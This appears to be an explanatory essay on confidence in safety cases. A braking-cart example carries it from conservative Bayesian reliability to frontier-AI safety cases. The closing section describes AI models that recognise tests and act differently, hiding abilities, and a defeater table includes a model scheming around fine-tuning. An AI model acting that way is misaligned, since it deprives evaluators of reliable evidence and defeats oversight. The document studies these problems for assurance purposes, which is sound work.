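The worst rate also depends on how many future missions the assessor considers. For the next 1,000 missions, the worst rate is about 1 in 1,400, and the probability of at least one collision is at most 3.1%. Over an unlimited future, the upper limit on that probability returns to 11.5%, because a fault rare enough to have gone undetected so far would eventually cause a collision.

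In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use this kind of calculation to plan the introduction of self-driving vehicles. They fix an acceptable risk and calculate the confidence horizon, which is how much further the vehicles can operate before reaching that risk. If the cart's owner accepts a 1% chance of a collision in each stage, the horizon after 1,000 missions without a collision is about 245 more. If those are also collision-free, the next stage can be about 300 missions. A fleet of ten carts would reach its horizon ten times as fast, so the owner should measure the horizon in missions rather than months.

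In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) also apply this reasoning to claims of a very low but non-zero failure rate. Like Ord and colleagues, they find that doubt about such a claim can add far more to the risk than the claimed rate does. Accident-free operation reduces the risk only slowly. With 80% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000, it takes about 1,000 demands without an accident to bring the worst-case risk down to 1 in 10,000.

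### When the record stops counting

The figure of 4.6 in 100,000 applies only if the cart's use stays the same. Suppose all 1,000 missions took place indoors and the owner now sends the cart into the yard on 30% of missions. In the worst case, the whole 11.5% is the probability of a fault that is harmless indoors but always causes a collision in the yard. Indoor missions can't reveal such a fault, so the risk on the next mission is 0.3 × 0.115, or about 3.5%, which is about 750 times the earlier figure. A heavier load or new software can have the same effect. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) addresses the problem of applying earlier evidence to a changed system or a changed use.

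Even a gradual shift in operating conditions can matter. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) gives an invented example with five kinds of driving conditions. Five cars cover 500 miles without an accident, but they meet the most dangerous conditions more often than expected, so the estimated share of those conditions rises from 10% to about 23%. The estimated accident rate falls in every condition, yet with Popov's inputs the overall average rises from 2.3 to about 2.5 per 1,000 miles. A calculation that treats all miles alike would show an improvement. Popov argues that conservative Bayesian inference can be too optimistic for this reason. The objection is sound for a vehicle on public roads but weaker for a cart on one named floor, provided somebody checks that the cart's missions are alike.

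The missions also have to be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims. If a fault in the cart can cause failures only in windy weeks, 1,000 missions in one calm summer provide about as much evidence about that fault as a single test.

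The calculation also treats 0.885 as the probability that the collision rate is exactly zero, which requires the assumptions to hold on every mission. But the assessor allowed half of the 1% doubt about the state estimate for random errors that could occur on any mission. If 0.5% of missions have such an error and one error in fifty causes a collision, these errors alone add about 10 collisions per 100,000 missions, more than twice the calculated limit. The assessor therefore has to estimate the risk from these errors separately. The 1,000 missions must also be new, because the 150 earlier missions have already raised confidence in the disturbance bound.

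A single collision invalidates the argument because it shows that the rate is not zero. With no other information, the worst case is then that the cart almost always crashes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that an assessor can avoid this result by also stating how probable various low but non-zero rates are. In one example, the assessor wants about 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 demands if one of them fails. The conservative method, which uses only a few facts about the same prior, needs 46,861 and 52,320 respectively. The paper also notes that keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count after the repair.

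For the cart, the record has to include more than collisions. If the accelerometer shows a push of 1.2 m/s² on a mission that ends safely, the disturbance bound is false and the theorem no longer gives a rate of zero. The designer would have to prove a version with a larger bound, and the assessor would need a new joint confidence for it. The assessor would miss this problem if the log stored only "no collision". Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, reach a similar conclusion about safety monitors in self-driving cars. Records that count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. It can be hard to tell which error occurred. A safe stop does not show that braking was necessary,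 so somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

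## Putting the assumptions and their confidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To decide whether to switch the cart on, its owner needs more than a theorem and a figure of 0.885. The owner needs to know what each confidence value is based on and what could change it.

### From a theorem to an argument

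Bloomfield and Rushby build a case from claims and argument steps. In each step, one or more subclaims support the claim above them, and a side condition states what must be true for the reasoning to work. The braking theorem is one such step. Its subclaims are the cart's assumptions, and its side conditions are that the proof is correct and that the list of assumptions is complete.

```
TOP CLAIM  On its next mission on the named floor, at up to
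           10 m/s, the cart stops before the wall.
  |
  +-- STEP  The braking theorem
        |
        +-- SIDE CONDITIONS
        |     The proof is correct             0.999
        |     The list is complete             no figure yet
        |
        +-- ASSUMPTIONS            CONFIDENCE  EVIDENCE
              1 Model class            0.97    varied brake tests
              2 Disturbance bound      0.98    150 logged missions
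              3 State estimate         0.99    surveyed floor marks
              4 Numerical computation  0.996   exact recalculation
              5 Specification          0.95    reviews, planted errors
              6 Starting state         settled start-up tests
              7 Actuator limits        settled brake bench test
              8 Timing                 settled logged brake delays
```

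The proof has its own line in the safety case, as evidence for the theorem's "if … then". The 0.001 of doubt that the assessor had included under the numerics moves to that line, so confidence in the numerics rises from 0.995 to 0.996. The doubts still total 11.5%, so the lower bound on the joint confidence is still 0.885.

A side condition is logically another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby list it separately because such conditions are often the main source of doubt. They also distinguish what was measured from what the measurement is supposed to show. For the disturbance bound, the measured claim is that the logs of 150 missions contain no push above 1 m/s², and the useful claim is that the next mission won't have one either. Hardly anyone would dispute what the logs contain, so nearly all of the 2% doubt is about whether the next mission will be like the logged ones.

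### Raising doubts and settling them

Reviewers then look for defeaters, specific reasons some part of the case might be wrong. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) sort them by what they cast doubt on. For the disturbance bound, a rebutting defeater would be a log entry showing a push of 1.2 m/s², which would make the claim false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as an accelerometer that may have been too insensitive to register a knock. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim doesn't follow even from sound evidence, such as all 150 missions having taken place in one dry month.

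Bloomfield and Rushby treat a claim, and every claim above it, as unsupported until somebody settles any defeater that concerns it. An engineer shoves the cart and finds the shove in the log, which shows that the worry about the accelerometer was a false alarm. The record stays in the case so that the next reviewer does not have to ask again. Another defeater, that a worker in a hurry can switch the filter off, is true, so the designer puts the switch behind a lock and adds a ninth assumption, that the filter stays on. Nobody can settle the worry about the dry month until the weather changes, so it remains a residual doubt, for which the assessor has already subtracted 1.3 percentage points.

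A defeater that proves an assumption false leaves the top claim unsupported, but does not prove it false. It would be a fallacy to conclude that the cart will crash because an assumption has failed, since "if A then B" does not imply "if not A then not B".

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by counting eliminated defeaters. In their example, a program has four blocks of code, any of which might contain a glaring error, and one successful test runs through three of them. Confidence is then "3 out of 4", which they insist is not 75%. The count is a useful record of progress, but it doesn't belong in the sum of doubts, because it gives a loose sensor mounting the same weight as an overhanging load, and an assessor could raise it by listing trivial doubts and dismissing them.

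### Logic first, numbers last

Assurance 2.0 requires the assessor to check the logic first, meaning that the top claim follows from the claims below it and that the evidence is good enough to accept each of those as true. If the cart's top claim had left out "at up to 10 m/s", the argument would have a gap, because the brake tests stop at that speed, and no confidence value would reveal it. The assessor then searches for defeaters. In practice these two stages alternate, since a confirmed defeater changes the argument and somebody has to check the new version. The assessor calculates confidence only for a case that has passed both.

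Some doubts will remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby grade them by the risk they pose. The table uses the earlier illustration, in which a collision occurs on one mission in ten if the specification is wrong and on one in fifty if anything else fails. The owner's assumed threshold for concern is a risk of 0.1% per mission.

| Grade | Meaning | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt exceeds the threshold | The modelled outline may be too short (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%) |
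| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but several together might exceed it | The brake may fade in an untested condition (0.03 × 0.02 = 0.06%) |
| Manageable | A class of minor doubts stays below the threshold in total | The doubts about everything except the specification, after more work (0.096%) |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold | Rounding moves the braking point by less than a millimetre |

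Each doubt other than the one about the specification is minor, but together they add up to a risk of 0.13%, which is not yet manageable. More brake tests, a check of the speed reading and a rewrite of the table-reading code would reduce the total to 0.096%. A finished case cannot contain a significant doubt, and the load survey would only reduce the risk from the specification to 0.2%, so the designer would also have to do something else, such as fit a barrier that stops overhanging loads from entering the floor.

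Bloomfield and Rushby allow an assessor either to quantify acceptable residual doubts or to leave them out of the confidence calculation. For stacked assumptions, only quantifying them is safe. Leaving out the cart's minor doubts would remove 6.5 of its 11.5 percentage points of doubt.

### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

A claim such as "the cart has fewer than one collision per million missions" contains a probability, and a safety case can also state the assessor's confidence in that claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first internal and the second external. They suggest using the internal probability for random variation and the external one for doubt about the evidence.

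The cart's 0.885 mixes the two, because it covers both random sensor errors and lasting faults on the next mission. To separate them, the assessor can start with what varies from mission to mission. Suppose strong pushes occur on at most 2% of missions, dangerous sensor errors on 0.5%, and one in fifty of either leads to a collision. The collision rate is then at most

(0.02 + 0.005) × 0.02 = 0.0005,

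or one mission in 2,000.

The remaining doubts are about whether this calculation applies. They are 3% for the model class, 5% for the specification, 0.5% for the numerics and the proof, and 0.5% for a lasting sensor fault. Under the uniform prior, the 150 clean missions leave a 4.7% chance that strong pushes occur on more than 2% of missions, and the dry month adds 1.3%. The total is 15%. If we take the sensor error rate and the "one in fifty" as given, we can therefore claim at least 85% confidence that the cart hits the wall on no more than one mission in 2,000.

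The claim of fewer than one collision per million missions would fail on the assessor's own figures, because sensor errors alone would cause about 100. Even with perfect sensors, showing that strong pushes are rare enough would take about 60,000 clean missions.

### Graydon and Holloway's objections

Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods of calculating confidence in a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Where they could, they altered a method's own published example, so that its supporters could not easily blame the choice of inputs. They found that nine of the methods produced implausible results. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce, and the third had an example that was hard to vary.

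In one of their examples, an argument covers 21 hazards, and the evidence about one of them changes from good to very bad while the claims about the others remain strong. The method's score for the sufficiency of the whole argument falls only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the argument still passes. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0 such a case would never get as far as numerical assessment, because nobody would judge the weak claim true.

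That reply is hardly necessary for stacked assumptions, because their joint confidence cannot exceed the lowest individual confidence, whatever the correlations. If 20 assumptions have a confidence of 0.99 and one has 0.05, the joint confidence is at most 0.05. But the objection still applies within a single assumption. If one of the 150 missions had brought a push of 1.2 m/s², the uniform prior would give 98.7% for the next mission instead of 99.3%. A reader might well overlook that drop, even though the one push would show that the claimed bound is false. Graydon and Holloway are right that somebody should investigate any unfavourable result, however good the total looks.

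The result can also depend on how an assessor divides the claims. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the same problem with an average. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived and answer that each part of a divided test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole, so the result would change "appropriately".

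This answer is weak. Under the uniform prior, each of ten batches of 15 clean missions gives 94.1%, and so does their average. The same 150 missions taken together give 99.3%, so splitting the evidence makes the doubt nine times as large. For stacked assumptions, the chain rule keeps the total constant if the assessor divides the original doubt among the parts. An assessor who instead gives each part a routine 0.99 will turn a 1% doubt about the state estimate into 6% by splitting it into six lines. The objection therefore still applies to careless assessors, but a reviewer can catch the error by comparing the totals before and after a split.

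In the oddest example, a method based on Bayesian networks gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when confidence in the completeness of its hazard list was 85%. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% gave 90.0%, and cutting it to 0.1% still gave 86.4%, so someone with almost no confidence in the list would remain fairly sure that the system was safe. Bloomfield and Rushby instead multiply by the confidence in the list, which gives 76.5%, 89.9% and about 0.1% in the same three cases.

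That reply works, and it also applies to the cart. If the assessor gives a 2% probability that something unlisted will break the guarantee, the lower bound falls from 0.885 to 0.865, and at 15% it falls to 0.735. But no formula can determine which probability is right, and Graydon and Holloway make the more general complaint that nobody has a trustworthy source for such inputs.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the methods work. In the one experiment they discuss, 31 master's students rated the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student judged the same argument twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 category. They propose better tests, which would check whether different people applying a method to one argument get similar results, whether different sound arguments about one system give similar results, and whether systems with high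 calculated confidence have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's reply addresses the counterexamples but reports no such tests, so the objection still applies, including to the cart. It weakens the figure of 0.885 more than it weakens comparisons between the cart's assumptions.

### What each method asks of the assessor

In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) count the choices an assessor has to make with each of three methods. One is based on Bayesian networks, one is based on Dempster-Shafer theory, and the third is Certus, their own language for combining verbal ratings. The table applies their counts to a theorem with five assumptions and adds three other methods.

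| Method | For each assumption | For the theorem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | One confidence | Nothing more | Lowest possible joint confidence |
| Bayesian network | One probability | 7 choices | One probability |
| Dempster-Shafer | A verdict and a rating of how sure it is | 13 choices | A verdict and a rating |
| Subjective logic | Belief, disbelief and uncertainty | Two further opinions | Belief, disbelief and uncertainty |
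| Certus | One of nine verbal levels | One ready-made rule, or up to 59,049 cases | A verbal level |
| Three-valued logic | True, false or uncertain | Whether the side conditions hold | True, false or uncertain |

The seven choices for the Bayesian network are how the assumptions combine, how much doubt remains if they all hold, and a weight for each assumption. Unlike the other methods, a network can represent a common cause, such as wind that affects both the push and the sensor, but somebody has to think of the cause and draw the arrows. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that software that builds a network from a safety case cannot add these dependencies, because the case does not contain them.

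Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave part of a judgement open. The assessor might assign 0.90 to "the disturbance bound holds", 0.02 to "it fails" and 0.08 to "either". Belief in the bound is then 0.90, and its plausibility, which is one minus the belief that it fails, is 0.98. When evidence is thin, this shows the assessor's uncertainty more openly than a single number would. But the theory has many competing rules for combining judgements, and assessors who choose different rules can get different results from the same inputs.

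Subjective logic also keeps uncertainty separate from belief and disbelief. Herd and colleagues extend it to whole arguments with a "compositional semantics", a fixed rule for each kind of link, so that confidence in the top claim can be calculated from the parts of the argument. Each link needs two opinions, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one if it is false. In their small example, three items of evidence with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give the top claim a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even perfect evidence would give a belief of only 0.86, because every link adds some uncertainty.

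To be cautious, Herd and colleagues assume total disbelief in a conclusion whose premise is false. For the cart, that would mean a collision is certain whenever an assumption fails. If only one violation in twenty leads to a collision, the assessor should enter a disbelief of 0.05 instead. The semantics also assumes that the evidence is independent. The number of opinions to collect grows with the size of the argument.

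It does handle side conditions well. The assessor can keep one explicit ("0.885, provided that the list is complete") or "consume" it, which means subtracting the doubt about it from the figure and marking the condition as used so that nobody subtracts that doubt again further up. If the doubt about the list is 2%, consuming the condition lowers the figure to 0.865.

In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) avoid numbers because a number does not show how somebody arrived at it. They call a claim true or false only if the evidence points clearly one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and its methods are sound. The assessor may treat any other claim as an assumption if somebody can enforce it or detect its failure in time. Otherwise the claim is uncertain. An uncertain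 side condition makes the conclusion uncertain, however strong the subclaims are.

By these standards the cart's specification is uncertain because nobody has surveyed the loads, so its top claim is uncertain too. That verdict is fair, but it doesn't help the owner choose between three days of surveying loads and 20 days of extra missions. People can also miss disagreements when they express confidence in words. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They contrast this with the *Challenger* disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers were worried about the seals in cold weather. The cart's assessor could keep the numbers and use the four criteria of Hafver and colleagues to record the basis for each one.

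### How long an assessment might take

Diemert and Weber also estimate how long the work takes. They modelled a tree of about 370 nodes, including claims and items of evidence, because that was the average size of six published safety cases. They assumed each judgement about evidence takes five minutes and each choice about an argument step takes 30 seconds. In the average case, four steps in five need only a default setting.

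| Method (about 350 nodes) | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Certus | 13 hours | 270 hours |
| Bayesian network | 14 hours | 18 hours |
| Dempster-Shafer | 26 hours | 34 hours |

These hours come from a model. Diemert and Weber chose its timings by intuition, without measuring how long assessors take, and call the results rough illustrations. Diemert also works for a company that sells safety-case tools.

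The gap between 14 and 26 hours depends almost entirely on the assumption that two ratings take twice as long as one. The tree has 132 items of evidence, so rating each item once takes 11 hours at five minutes per rating. The Dempster-Shafer method needs two ratings per item, which take 22 hours. If an assessor could give both ratings in the same five minutes, its total would fall to about 15 hours, and the three methods would take nearly the same time. The estimate for Bayesian networks covers a standard pattern of weights but excludes the work of tracing common causes. For a case as small as the cart's, any of the methods would take far less time than collecting the evidence.

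### Reading the result

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that an evaluator finish with a "sentencing statement", which gives the decision, the reasoning behind it, the doubts explored and the evidence that would have disproved the case. Graydon and Holloway complain that few methods specify how a confidence figure should lead to a decision, so the owner should set a target before seeing the result.

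Suppose the target is a joint confidence of 0.90. With the 2% doubt about the list included, the joint confidence lies between 0.865 and 0.95, so the owner cannot tell whether the cart meets the target. The five days of work identified earlier (surveying the loads, checking the speed reading and rewriting the table-reading code) would raise the lower end to 0.902. The range accounts only for uncertainty about how much the doubts overlap. If every doubt were twice as large, the original range would be 0.73 to 0.90.

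The largest doubt is a better guide to what the owner should do than the range is. For the cart, that doubt is about the specification, so until someone has surveyed the loads, the owner could allow only those that fit within the modelled outline.

The statement should also list what would reopen the case. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues distinguish leading indicators, which give early warning, from lagging ones, such as accident counts. Some indicators need continuous data, and others need checking only after an event such as a software release. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

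| Part of the case | Early warning | Stop and review |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | Stops gradually get longer | The brake fades during a stop |
| Disturbance bound | Pushes above 0.8 m/s² become more common | One push exceeds 1 m/s² |
| State estimate | The wheel sensor and the floor marks begin to disagree | The cart is closer or faster than its readings show |
| Numerical computation | None | Somebody changes the software or the braking table |
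| Specification | Workers ask to carry longer loads | A new type of load arrives |
| Completeness of the list | A near miss that no listed failure explains | A collision while every listed assumption holds |

The cart's readings give no early warning if the braking table is wrong, so the safety case also needs a fixed review date for someone to recalculate the table and check again what the workers are carrying.

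## Applying the method to general-purpose AI systems

Nobody can write down how a chatbot that gives medical advice or an agent that sends emails will behave, as the cart's designer can for the cart. So to apply the method to such a system, an assessor first needs a guarantee whose assumptions can be listed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a general form for such a guarantee.

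### World model, specification and verifier

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically what would happen in the world after each possible output. The specification states which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the probability of a violation. In the basic design, no output takes effect until the verifier approves it, so the AI can remain a black box.

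The result is a conditional guarantee like the cart's, and most of the cart's assumptions have a counterpart.

| Cart's assumption | Counterpart for a general-purpose AI | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | The world model includes every effect that matters to the specification | A validated model of how people respond to the AI's output |
| Disturbance bound | People and other systems stay within the range of behaviour that the world model allows | An agreed range |
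| State estimate | The system has the facts right, such as who is asking and why | An independent check, like the surveyed marks on the cart's floor |
| Numerical computation | The verifier never approves something false | Sound verifiers for very large networks |
| Specification | The formal statement covers everything that people would count as harm | A formal definition of harm for open-ended use |
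| The filter stays on | Every output goes through the verifier | Containment that a capable AI cannot get around |

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, and a strong guarantee needs at least level 8. The cart's proof reaches level 10 because it is a few lines of algebra that people can read and check. A company might instead give its chatbot a standard set of test questions and have another AI judge the answers against a written policy. Its verifier is at level 2 of 10, its specification at level 2 of 7, and its world model at level 0 of 5, because its assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Better proofs alone would not help this company much, since confidence that all three parts hold cannot exceed confidence in the weakest one.

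### People as disturbances

The largest gap is in the model of people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can make one that is both understandable and highly accurate, and they point out that such a model would amount to a human-level AI. They propose instead that the world model list a set of possible behaviors for each person, without assigning probabilities, and that a proof be required to cover all of them.

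This plays the same role as the cart's disturbance bound and brings the same trade-off. Suppose a chatbot tells a user how much of a painkiller to take. If the set contains only users who follow instructions, the proof does not cover a user who doubles the dose. If the set also contains a user who swallows the whole packet whatever the chatbot replies, no reply meets the specification, not even a refusal, just as no braking distance was enough for the cart when D was 5. The designer could change the specification to forbid only harm that the reply causes, but the verifier would then have to know what the user would have done without the reply, which again requires an accurate model of people.

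Replacing "harm" with something easier to measure can create another difficulty. The substitute may work well in ordinary use, but an AI that searches hard for outputs that score well on it may find the cases where it differs from harm. The cart's outline can be wrong in a similar way, but the cart does not search for loads that stick out.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε on each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least

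(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a task of 1,000 steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, that comes to 90.5%. This assumes that ε applies to each step given that the model was right on all the earlier ones. Without that condition, adding up the doubts about each step still gives 90%, so finding ε is a bigger problem than the choice of formula. The cart's engineers could drive 150 missions and measure the pushes, but people change their behaviour in response to the machine. For example, drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and a figure from the first year would then be out of date.

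### Guarantees from a learned world model

Robotics offers a case halfway between the cart and the chatbot. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter for failures that nobody can easily write as an equation, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. One network is a world model learned from camera images, like Seo and Bajcsy's. A second learns from labelled images which situations count as failures. The filter's value function satisfies

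V(z) = min { l(z), max_a E[V(z′)] },

where z is the first network's internal description of the scene, z′ is its prediction after action a, and l is the margin learned by the second network. The filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with the unfiltered controller.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assumes that the cart's second player makes the worst allowed push. Here an average over the network's predictions (the E) replaces that player, so the filter doesn't protect against an unlucky outcome unless the designer adds protection. Seo and Bajcsy's calibrated limit on the prediction error, described earlier, is one way to do so. Nakamura and colleagues write that even an exact solution would give an assurance only with respect to the data used to train the two networks. If no training image shows a bag with a hole in it, the first network may not predict the spill and the second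 may not recognise it, in which case the model class and the specification both fail because of the same gap in the data.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns about such shared data. It also explains why an accurate world model can still lead to unsafe decisions. A planner chooses the action with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to choose actions that the model overrates. Suppose an assessor tests a model on randomly chosen actions and finds it 99% accurate, but the model overrates the other 1% so much that they look better than all the rest. If the errors are independent, a planner that compares 100 actions will pick an overrated one 63% of the time.

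### The arguments for and against guaranteed safety

Proponents first point to the weakness of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. A written world model would also let regulators and the public challenge a developer's assumptions one by one, and much of the work of writing a good specification would not have to be repeated for each new AI.

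Proponents of guarantees based on a world model give three answers to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit.

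I find the last answer, that leaving assumptions out of an argument does not make them true, the most convincing. The second is much weaker. People reliably drive to work without being able to predict the traffic because they watch the road and adjust, and a dangerous AI could do the same. It would also need only one working plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every outcome that the world model allows.

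Sceptics can add that general-purpose AI lacks the stability that older safety arguments relied on. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists three differences from aircraft or nuclear plants. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it. Evaluators often have no agreed right answers to check the model against, so they argue that it is no worse than whatever it replaces. And a company whose product uses another firm's model may find that the model has changed without notice. A verifier that checks every output would partly address the first and third differences, because its proof does not depend on how the AI arrived at the output. It would not help with the second, because the specification has to define what a right answer is.

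The two sides disagree less about narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that translated code behaves the same as the original, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Neither proof needs a model of how people react to advice. This fits the results so far, in which formal methods have shown that a program meets a precise specification or that a small network behaves properly over a limited range of inputs. Formal methods cannot yet show that a chatbot's answers will not harm the people who read them.

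The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, is also cautious. It calls quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open research area, and technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for safety. It defines verification to include qualitative justifications as well as guarantees, so a "verified" system may have no proof. It treats validation, which checks whether the specification meets people's needs, as a separate task. Three of the eight people on its drafting committee, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, also co-authored the guaranteed-safety proposal, so the caution is unlikely to come from hostility to formal methods.

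### A safety case for a model that lacks dangerous cyber abilities

Developers can also argue from tests instead of a proof. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues examined an "inability" argument, that a model is safe because it cannot do the harm in question. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The two parts of this claim are that the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

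Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so the second part assumes that the developer will notice a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. It also assumes that an attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in that time, since none has in the past. An argument about what the model cannot do therefore depends on how fast its developer can react. Barrett and colleagues offer the example as an illustration, not as a strong case. They also note that the reasoning is circular. Monitoring is meant to deal with unknown attacks, but to judge whether a doubt about the monitoring is acceptable, the assessor has to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody can describe. The cart's assessor had the same trouble with the assumption that nothing was missing from the list.

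To quantify such doubts, they set up a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and gave each copy one of 40 expert roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. Each copy stated a probability, saw a summary of the panel's answers and answered again. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold.

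| Defeater | Probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data sets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace the monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut the model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Developers cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% |
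| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% |

Barrett and colleagues did not combine these figures, but the rules used for the cart also apply here. The probability that none of the eight holds is at most 27%, whatever the correlation between them, and about 0.03% if they are independent. They expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the eight, which is clearly necessary.

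I would not put much weight on the individual numbers. The results varied by only 4 to 7 points across ten runs of the panel, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that it is accurate. The 50 experts are one model with different instructions, so they share the same training and blind spots. Seven of the eight answers also lie between 62% and 73%, which suggests that the panel could barely distinguish between these defeaters. A panel of different models, or of models and people, would be a better test.

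### Why 95% overall needs 99.3% in each part

The seven-day claim rests on seven components. Three are claims about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and removing the model. Each of these has a side condition, for instance that a rehearsal resembled a real emergency. The seventh component is that no time is lost between the three stages. Barrett and colleagues asked how much confidence each would need for 95% overall, if all seven were equal. The sum of doubts gives

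7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 99.29%,

and the product gives

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.27%.

Each component can therefore have a doubt of only about 0.7%. Under the uniform prior used for the cart, reaching that level takes 138 trials without a failure. One component is the assumption that the developer would take the model offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false. A company can rehearse the procedure, but it cannot shut down a major product and lose the income 138 times to test whether its managers would do it.

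Adding the doubts is valid for any correlation between the assumptions, as Bloomfield and Rushby state, so 99.29% is the safer requirement. The paper is mistaken in saying that the sum assumes independence.

The confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% given earlier for the three stages, which were only illustrative assumptions, fall far short of this. The 48% for detection, for instance, is a confidence of 0.6 in the claim given its evidence, multiplied by 0.8 for the side condition. Summing the doubts from the three stages gives an overall confidence of zero, while multiplying the confidences gives 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the product exact because each stage presupposes the ones before it.

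They are right about the probability that the developer meets all three deadlines. But the 21.8% leaves out the seventh component, and 90% confidence in that component would lower the result to 19.6%. However, the claim is only that the whole response takes no more than a week. A developer who took two days to detect an attack but only three to revise the safety case would miss the first deadline and could still finish in time. The stages share the seven days, as the cart's errors shared a metre of floor, so the true confidence in the seven-day claim could be higher than the product.

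### When a model recognises a test

Assumptions about tests have already failed in practice. In 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had affected real websites. Treating an evaluation as harmless means assuming that the model's actions stay inside it. A single counterexample refutes that assumption, just as one push above 1 m/s² would refute the cart's disturbance bound. The UK AI Security Institute reported in the same year that newer models more often said they were being tested.

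This second finding matters because so much of the evidence about a model comes from tests. A developer may have capability scores, attempts by outside experts to provoke bad behaviour, and trials in a simulated office. If the model can tell that all of these are tests, and behaves differently when it can tell, they all mislead in the same direction, even though they have different authors and tasks. In an inability argument, the model would do worse than it could, and the developer would conclude that it lacked the ability.

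An illustrative calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would behave dangerously in real use. The developer runs ten tests, each of which exposes a dangerous model half the time, and a safe model always passes. If the tests are independent and the model passes them all, the doubt falls from 20% to 0.02%. Now suppose that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of recognising every test and behaving well throughout. After ten passes the doubt is

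0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) / (0.8 + 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰)) ≈ 2.5%,

which is 100 times as high. Another 1,000 tests of the same kind would leave it at 2.4%. The developer is in the position of the engineers who tested the cart's brake only when it was cold.

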